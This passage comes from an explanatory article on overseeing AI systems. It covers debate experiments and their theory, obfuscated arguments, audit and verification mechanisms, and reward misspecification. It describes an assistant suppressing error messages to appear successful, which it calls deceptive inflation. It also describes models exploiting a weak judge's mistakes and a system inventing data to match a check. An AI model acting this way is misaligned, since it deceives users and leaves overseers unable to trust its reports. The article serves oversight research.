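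For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the false answer half the time. The researchers call this *consultancy*. The debaters, advisers and judges came from a group of 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater and an adviser.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with stronger AI debaters and both people and language models as judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it verified or unverified.

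| Year | Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 2023 figures for judging with no help and for judging after reading the story are estimates. The first is based on the judges' starting confidence, which for most was close to 50% in each answer, and the second on the debaters' ratings of the questions.

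Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters. Single advisers revealed more, 5.8%, but their judges made more mistakes. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, evidence that an opponent who had read the story could have quoted. When a debate ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem, at 46%, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence.

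In 2023, judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated than when it acted as a single adviser, partly because it quoted less and repeated itself in debates. It was also a poor liar, and judges were right more often when it advised them falsely (87%) than when it advised them truthfully (74%). By 2024, AI debaters were stronger, and human judges were 10 points more accurate with debates than with a single adviser. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, judges became less accurate with one adviser but more accurate in debates, where the added skill helped the honest side more.

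Khan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the quotations. Language-model judges did best when they saw quotations alone, worse when they also saw the debaters' arguments, and worst when they saw arguments without quotations. The researchers warn that a liar who didn't need verified evidence could invent a different story in which the false answer was correct. A verified quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out its context, but the opponent can quote the missing lines.

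In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as judges and 128 questions per task. Three tasks involved an article that the judge could not see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. On the three article tasks, they also did better with debate than without help, but better still when they could read the article. On the other six, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone.

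Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also let the adviser choose its answer. Judges believed it as readily when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. In debates where one model chose its answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice.

### Replications with newer models

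*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) kept the hidden stories and evolved debate strategies to make them more persuasive.<br>

Most of the later experiments, unlike *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, had no hidden text that a program could check quotations against. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultation with one adviser. Participants with mainstream views and those with sceptical views improved by about the same amount.

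Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and well below the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations in a different study. The two studies also used different questions and judges, so the lack of verified quotations may explain only part of that gap.

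Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offers a possible explanation for the difference from experiments on code and logic. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic joined in. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

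Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained only on a weaker judge's verdicts soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes on mathematics problems. Adding a critic prevented this only with limits on the players, because the critic could also learn to exploit the judge.

### What perfect debaters could settle

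In theory, debate can handle far harder questions than these. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, the first debater can win if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge decides for the first debater. Without debaters, the judge can answer only what it can compute itself, but one statement from one debater lets it answer any question that has a short, checkable proof. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the calculation takes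 exponentially long. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Single-prover methods such as sum-check can reach the same class, but unlike debate, they need random challenges. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computation, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for human debate rather than a prediction.

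Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits such a judge has to read. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit of s simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads which gate it is, its stated output and its two inputs, which takes

log₂ s + 3

bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is 43 bits. Forty of them identify the gate, and at most two come directly from the state.

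If every one of n input bits can affect the answer, the judge needs at least log₂ n reads, because k reads can lead to at most 2ᵏ different places. A million-bit input therefore requires about 20 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some fixed multiple of log₂ n reads is enough for every problem debate can decide efficiently. A judge who chooses at random what to read and accepts a one-in-three chance of error still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

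### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving dispute works because the rival always knows which half is false. Suppose instead that the rival knows the warehouse's true total but not the weight of any single crate. It can tell that the system's total is wrong, but it has to guess which half to dispute in each round. If the system puts the whole error in one crate, the rival has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds.

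Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem arose in debates between people. They had already found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For instance, to stop a model from making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later, the opponent could question a saved copy of the model. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had continued, so it couldn't adjust its answer accordingly. But they had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

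Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows how to compute in a reasonable time.

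This example might not fool a judge, since the honest argument is clearly easier to check. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious cases in physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. The dishonest debater keeps introducing claims that would be true if its answer were right and that otherwise each have about an even chance of being true. Eventually, it is either defending a true claim or has established enough false ones to support its answer.

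A sound argument can look much like a flawed one to the judge. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps, and a single error would ruin either one. One is sound and the other has one false step. In both cases, the opponent says there must be an error but can't find it. A judge who checks one random step of the flawed argument has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. An argument that fails only if many of its steps are false is safer, because if it does fail, random checks will probably find a false step.

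Debaters may be unable to write out every step for a program to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in a form people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own computation was short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify in full. In complexity theory, this reduces the range of debate from PSPACE to *MA*, the class of problems whose proofs are short enough to write out and check, with some help from random choices. An expert may be justifiably confident of much that falls outside this range, because the confidence comes from experience rather than an argument a layperson could follow.

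### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the rival doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, defends an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely the prover's claims are to be true.

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
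2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses if it is wrong. Larger errors count for more. Before the last step, the protocol measures an error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. At the last step, it compares the estimator's probability with the person's judgement.

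Suppose a dishonest prover supports a conclusion with ten subclaims that must all be true, but one is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but also estimates that exactly one is false, which makes the conclusion false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points, so it gains little even though the estimator never found the flaw.

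A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. It can assign each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true and still insist that one is false. To prevent this, the honest prover needs a *ρ-stable* argument: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

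Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong. If these errors are equally likely to fall on any favourable study, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be overturned. So ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

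Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument of depth d can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average payoff to at most the prover's rate of correct answers multiplied by this amount, plus a small error η. More computation by the estimator makes η smaller. A prover that often lies therefore earns less on average than one that always tells the truth.

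In the crate dispute, both halves must be right at every step, so ρ = 2, and 20 rounds reduce the guaranteed payoff to about one two-millionth. Training on a payoff that small could take millions of debates. An argument with ρ = 4 and a depth of 3 guarantees a payoff of 1/256, which is much easier to learn from.

The proof also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and that the final human judgement is correct. The number of subclaims at each step, q, must be small because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

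The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training will produce the estimator it needs. It shows only that a suitable estimator exists, by constructing one with a procedure that requires the true answers. In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who joined as authors had found that the original definition of stability didn't work, and they replaced it with the one above.

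If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff still holds. Mathematical proofs are a natural example of unstable arguments, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

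## Choosing what to check after hearing the report

Most of the guarantees so far hold against a reporter who would try any false report, however small its chance of success. Economists usually study a reporter who weighs the gain from a lie against the consequences of being caught. An overseer who can punish such a reporter may need few checks, as long as the expected punishment for each lie outweighs the expected gain.

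### When a lie doesn't pay

Suppose a lie is worth g to the reporter, the overseer checks it with probability q, and a reporter caught lying loses P. On average the lie gains g − qP, so a reporter who cares only about the average won't tell it if

qP > g

P covers everything the reporter loses, including any repayment of g.

Suppose a contractor runs the warehouse and files the list, and the owner pays a dollar for every kilogram on it. Overstating one crate by 200 kilograms would earn the contractor an extra $200. The owner weighs some crates at random, so the chance of checking that crate is the fraction of crates weighed.

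| Most the contractor can lose | Chance of a check needed | Crates to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| $10,000 | 2% | 20,972 |
| $1,000 | 20% | 209,716 |
| $200 | 100% | All 1,048,576 |

If the penalty is large enough, 300 weighings deter a lie even though they would almost never catch it. The owner has to do nearly all the checking that the penalty was meant to avoid if the penalty is capped at a low amount. A contractor that only has to give the money back is no worse off for lying than for telling the truth, even if the lie is certain to be discovered.

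The penalty also has to grow with the size of the lie. A contractor who overstates the weight of each of a million crates by 10 kilograms gains $10 million. The owner is almost certain to find out, but the contractor still profits if he can lose only $700,000. An AI model doesn't pay fines, so training would have to take the place of the penalty.

The timing of a check is one limit on how much an overseer can penalize a lie. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that an overseer who checks before handing over a reward can withhold it from a liar. If the check comes afterwards, the liar has already had some benefit from the reward.

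### Checking large claims more often

An overseer who hears the report first can check tempting claims more often than modest ones. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies an auditor who sets a separate audit probability for each possible report, assuming the people reporting will respond in whatever way is worst for the auditor.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out the best probabilities for a home exam. Students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the examiner can call some of them in for a supervised test that reveals their true score. No grade can be lower than −ξ. The examiner picks a floor γ and gives that grade, without a check, to anyone who reports γ or less. The examiner checks a higher report t with probability

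(t − γ)/(t + ξ)

A student whose report is true gets t, and a student caught lying gets −ξ. With a floor of 0.5 and ξ = 0, the examiner checks a report of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A student who falsely reports 0.8 therefore gets 0.8 with probability 62.5% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Any other lie also gets at most 0.5 on average, and an honest student always gets at least 0.5.

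With fewer checks, weak students receive grades they haven't earned. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trade-off is as follows.

| Floor γ | Lowest possible grade | Students checked | Average overgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 40% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15% | 0.125 |
| 0 | −1 | 31% | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 7% | 0.125 |

Meir and colleagues proved that this family of rules is optimal among those that make honesty the best choice and never punish an honest student. For any such rule, some floor does at least as well on both the number of checks and the overgrading, whatever the distribution of scores.

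### Verifying one aspect of a case

Sometimes the overseer can refuse a liar's request but can't punish the lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. Whether it is justified depends on several facts, called *aspects*, and the listener can verify only one. For example, a job applicant might describe two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one former boss. The listener announces a rule in advance, chosen to minimise the chance of accepting an unjustified request or rejecting a justified one.

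In the first example, the speaker knows two numbers, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The listener should accept only if the numbers add up to at least 1. Half of all pairs do, so a listener who checks nothing is wrong half the time, whether they accept everyone or no one.

A listener who ignores the speaker and always checks the first number does best to accept if it is at least 1/2. This gives an error of 1/4. The listener does better to let the speaker choose which number to show, and to accept if it is at least some threshold z. For a threshold of 1/2 or more, there are two kinds of mistake:

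- The listener rejects a justified pair if both numbers are below z, which has probability (2z − 1)²/2.
- The listener accepts an unjustified pair if one number is at least z but the other is too small, which has probability (1 − z)².

The total error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. With this threshold, the listener wrongly rejects the pair (0.6, 0.6) and wrongly accepts (0.7, 0.2). A threshold of 1/2 would never reject a justified pair, but it would accept so many unjustified ones that the error would return to 1/4.

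No rule can bring the chance of a mistake below 1/6, however complicated its messages or random choices. To prove this, Glazer and Rubinstein compare three speakers at a time. The first has a justified pair, such as 0.6 and 0.5. The other two have unjustified pairs that each share a number with it, such as 0.6 and 0.2 for the second speaker and 0.3 and 0.5 for the third. Suppose all three send the message that is best for the first. If the listener rejects, the first speaker loses a justified request. If the listener accepts after checking that the first number is 0.6, he also wrongly accepts the second speaker, and if he accepts after checking that the second number is 0.5, he wrongly accepts the third. The chances of a mistake for the three speakers therefore add up to at least 1.

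All possible pairs of numbers form a square. Glazer and Rubinstein pick out nine triangles in it, each covering 1/18 of the area, and put them in three groups of three. Every point in one triangle of a group forms such a trio with a point in each of the other two. Each group therefore contributes at least 1/18 to the error, so the total error is at least 1/6. The threshold of 2/3 has an error of exactly 1/6, so it is optimal.

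Choosing the aspect by a coin toss doesn't help here. If the speaker states both numbers and the listener checks one at random, a speaker with an unjustified pair can tell the truth about one number, exaggerate the other, and pass the check half the time, so the error is again 1/4.

A coin toss does help when one aspect is uninformative without the other. Suppose a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. Each witness has told one of ten stories, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. If the lawyer must report both stories and the judge investigates one witness at random, the judge errs only when the stories match, which happens 10% of the time. The lawyer then has to lie about one witness, and the judge misses the lie half the time, so the error rate is 5%, compared with 9% for the best rule without a coin toss.

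With two aspects, the listener can always keep the error to 1/3 or less. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting every request gives an error of δ, and checking one aspect at random gives an error of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two errors is at most 1/3, whatever δ is.

The listener doesn't have to be bound by the rule, either. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the speaker has a best response to the optimal rule that gives the listener no reason to depart from it.

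### Learning everything from one test

The listener in these examples makes a yes-or-no decision. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) instead let the reporter's reward vary with how good the listener believes the truth to be, and found that one check can then reveal everything.

In their main example, a firm wants to know a job candidate's skill at mathematics, x, and at coding, y, but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the total, x + y, is as high as possible. The firm asks the candidate to report the share of the total that comes from mathematics,

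p = x/(x + y)

The firm then tests mathematics with probability p and coding with probability 1 − p. The test reveals one skill exactly, and the firm works out the other from p.

For a candidate with 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, the true share is 0.75. A test of mathematics shows 0.6, which the firm divides by 0.75 to get a total of 0.8. A test of coding shows 0.2, which it divides by 0.25 to get the same total. A false share changes what the firm concludes from each test:

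| Share reported | Total inferred from a mathematics test | Total inferred from a coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (true) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The average reward is the same whatever the candidate reports, because p × x/p + (1 − p) × y/(1 − p) is always x + y. Reporting a lower share for mathematics raises the reward from a mathematics test but makes that test less likely. The candidate therefore can't gain on average by lying, and one who dislikes risk strictly prefers the truth, since a lie turns a certain reward into a gamble.

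In another version, the candidate states both skills, the firm tests each with probability proportional to its claimed level, and it treats anyone caught lying as having no skill. If the same candidate claims 0.6 in both, the firm tests coding half the time. The candidate's apparent total is then 1.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, compared with 0.8 for an honest report.

### The condition on the reporter's payoff

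Whether this works depends on how the reporter's reward combines the two skills. Let V(x, y) be the reward for convincing the firm that the skills are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0 and a reward that never falls as either skill rises. One check can reveal everything exactly when, for all x and y,

V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y)

To see why, consider a candidate who is good at mathematics but can't code. The candidate gets V(x, 0) by being honest, and V(x, y) by claiming both skills unless the firm tests coding. To deter the lie, the firm must test coding with probability at least 1 − V(x, 0)/V(x, y). Similarly, to deter a candidate who can only code, it must test mathematics with probability at least 1 − V(0, y)/V(x, y). The firm has only one test, so these two minimum probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

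With more than two skills, a similar inequality must hold for every way of dividing the claim into parts. The parts can overlap and have weights, as long as the weights of the parts containing each skill add up to one. The inequality always holds if V is *submodular*, meaning that improving one skill adds no more to the reward when the other skills are strong than when they are weak.

The method fails when the skills are worth much more together than apart. Suppose the reward is the lower of the two skills. A candidate with 1 in both earns 1, but a candidate with 1 in one skill and 0 in the other earns nothing, and so loses nothing by claiming both. The firm would have to test each skill with certainty, which it can't do with one test. A legal contract that one bad clause can ruin has the same structure. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can't avoid mistakes for the same reason, because in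 their example 0.6 and 0.6 together earn acceptance while 0.6 and 0 earn nothing.

A contractor paid by the kilogram does meet the condition, because the payment is a plain sum over the crates. After hearing the whole list, the owner can weigh one crate, chosen at random with probability proportional to its listed weight. If the listed weight is right, the owner pays for everything on the list, and if it is wrong, the owner pays nothing. Suppose the rate is a dollar per kilogram and the contractor lists a 20-kilogram crate at 220 kilograms, which would add $200 to the payment. The owner picks that crate with probability 220 divided by the listed total, and the contractor then loses a dollar for every kilogram of that total. The average loss is therefore $220, which is more than the $200 gain.

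If the owner drew every crate with equal probability, the average loss would be only about $128 for a typical warehouse, and the lie would pay. With the weighted draw, an 8-bit reading deters every profitable lie about a list of more than 8 million bits, because one weighing puts a payment of over $100 million at risk.

The owner has to know what the contractor stands to gain, but not how likely different weights are. Suppose the contractor has stolen a 100-kilogram crate worth $5,000 and leaves it on the list. The risk of a check costs the contractor $100 on average, which cancels the $100 payment for the missing crate but doesn't offset what the contractor gains by hiding the theft.

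Honest mistakes are another weakness. If the contractor's scale reads slightly differently from the owner's, an honest contractor could lose the whole payment. Carroll and Egorov note that mistakes matter less when the candidate reports only a share, since a small error in the share leads to only a small error in the firm's conclusion. Reporting only a share also gives the firm a reason to carry out the test. A firm that has heard both skills and expects honesty learns nothing more from testing, so it may be tempted to skip the test to save even a small cost.

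### When the reporter steers the check

Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, studied the same kind of conversation from the reporter's side. A seller knows which of a product's attributes are good. The buyer can't commit to a rule but can check one attribute before deciding whether to buy. The seller names the k best attributes without saying how good they are. The buyer checks one of those at random and buys if it is good.

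Suppose only one of three attributes is good. A buyer who checks one at random, and buys if it is good, buys a third of the time. If the seller names the two best, the buyer buys half the time, and if the seller names only the best, the buyer always buys. The buyer knows the seller is steering the check, so a good result counts for less, which limits the price at which the seller can use this tactic. At a higher price, the buyer would rather check an attribute the seller left out, so the seller has to name more attributes.

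Making checks easier can make a report less informative. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender addresses a large audience whose members decide for themselves whether to verify the message. The sender chooses how much to reveal based partly on who will check as a result. When checking becomes easier, the sender's best message reveals strictly less, contrary to the usual logic of deterrence. This result depends on the audience choosing whether to check, so it may not apply to an overseer who sets the probability of a check in advance.

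### Tax returns in Denmark

Tax returns provide field evidence on deterrence, because tax offices can check some lines far more easily than others. Employers report wages directly to the tax office, which can compare them with the employee's return without an audit. When only the taxpayer reports the income, the office must investigate to check it.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested the difference in an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

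The first year's audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties also reported most income. Earlier audits and threatening letters both affected income that only the taxpayer reported, but not income that third parties also reported.

The deterrence condition predicts this pattern. When an employer has already reported the income, a false entry will almost certainly be caught, so the threat of an audit adds little. When no one else reports the income, the chance of a check is low, and a letter that raises it can change whether the person reports honestly. People weren't randomly assigned a kind of income, and those who are paid in different ways may also differ in honesty. But the letters were assigned at random, so differences in honesty can't explain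 why they worked on one kind of income. The employer's figure works as a trusted signal only if the employer and employee don't agree on a false one.

Audits measure only the evasion that auditors can find. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) argues that random audits reveal little about evasion by the very wealthy, because the samples include too few of them and the audits miss sophisticated schemes run through legal and financial intermediaries. Detecting those schemes would take far more resources than tax offices can devote to random audits.

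## Training a model on a signal that sees part of the outcome

A developer can train an AI model on the trusted signal to make reports that fit the signal more common. An audit compares the signal with a report the reporter has already chosen, but training tries many behaviors and strengthens those that score well, whether or not the developer intended them.

Suppose the warehouse system copies each crate's weight from its label, and the owner compares the total with the sealed scale. A misread label almost always changes the total, so a match is good evidence that the list is right. The owner then starts rewarding the system for every match. The system can earn the reward by reading all the labels carefully, or by looking up the total and spreading it evenly over the crates. Both lists match the scale, so the reward doesn't favor the true one. If the invented list takes less work, the system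 may well learn to produce it, and a match will no longer be evidence that the system read the labels.

Random weighings make a better training signal. If the owner weighs one randomly chosen crate after each list and rewards the model when that crate's entry is correct, the average reward equals the share of true entries, so only a completely true list gets the maximum. But a single false entry lowers the average by less than a millionth, which is probably too little for training to correct.

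### When a measure leaves something out

Training can also move the outcome into a different cell by improving what the signal measures at the expense of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this leaves the user worse off.

In their model, the user values L attributes of the world, and the user's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the system can't raise them all indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system receives a *proxy*, a measure that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and raises the proxy as far as it can.

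If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the signal omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the signal includes.

This may or may not hurt the user overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but include only the first two in the proxy. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. Suppose no score can fall below zero and the service starts with high diversity and well-being.

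| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the total value rises and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

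The floors limit the loss here. A second theorem gives the condition under which lowering them can make the loss as large as you like. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the achievable states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. If and only if this holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to or below any chosen level, however low, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, the condition means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. It fails if the user would trade one attribute for another at a fixed rate forever and resources allow the trade at the same rate, because utility then stays the same however far the trade goes.

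The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that optimisation continues without limit. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The designers can also keep revising the proxy to include whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to optimise until all four scores are 5. Revising the proxy works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers review it. If the system might waste resources in the worst possible way, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

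A measure can fail even when it includes the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where the measure also gives a small reward for a means of reaching the goal. The agent that scores best stays where it can collect that reward and never goes on to the goal.

### When people judge only what they can see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the signal is a person's preference between two of the model's attempts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when that person sees only part of each attempt. The person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximises the apparent value of the model's behaviour. On average,

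apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two ways the result can differ from the best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the model increases the average overestimation and so looks better. In *overjustification*, it reduces the average underestimation but does less good, like an employee who spends so long documenting work that they get little done.

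They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the person sees, at least one of these must occur whenever training favours a behaviour that isn't truly best over one that is. The favoured behaviour has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so by the equation, overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

One of their examples shows both. An assistant has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a program that needs it. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more point. The user reads only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5.

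| Next step | True value, even odds of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability the user gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. At 50% suspicion, the user values a hidden failure at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. Hiding errors then has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore favors hiding errors, although showing them has a higher true value. This is deceptive inflation, and the user overestimates the outcome by 1.5 points on average.

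The assistant no longer benefits from hiding errors once the user's suspicion exceeds 5/6, but high suspicion creates another problem. When the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after the driver. To a user with 90% suspicion, however, the resulting log looks like a concealed failure. Training therefore leads the assistant to attempt the installation openly, which is called overjustification, because this user rates a visible failure above a silent log.

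The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved. A user who knew that the assistant always tried the installation and hid errors would take silence to mean failure, and the apparent value of hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. In practice, the assistant changes throughout training, so the user would have to keep updating their beliefs about it.

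### Recovering the true objective

A developer who knows what the person believes after seeing each log can try to correct for those beliefs. Let G list the true value of each possible course of events, and let B be the table of probabilities the person assigns to them after seeing each log. The person's choices depend only on BG, the expected value given each log. If an adjustment G′ averages to zero under the person's beliefs for every log, adding it to G leaves all the feedback unchanged.

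Some adjustments are impossible, because the value of a course of events is the sum of rewards for the individual states it passes through. Let Γ be the operation that turns rewards for states into these sums. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback determines G, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

In words, no adjustment other than zero may both average to zero under every belief and arise from rewards for individual states.

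The driver example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learned objective could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed, offset it with a low value for success without suppression, and still predict every human choice. A second example meets the condition, and the feedback is enough.

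Ordinary training had failed in four small simulations, and correcting for the person's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them. In one of those three, according to the theory, the feedback still left room for a bad objective, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. When the feedback leaves no such room, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. The harder problem is finding out what people believe about a complex system.

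### Training with an imperfect lie detector

A detector that looks inside the model gives people more information. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with such a detector makes a model honest or teaches it to lie without being detected.

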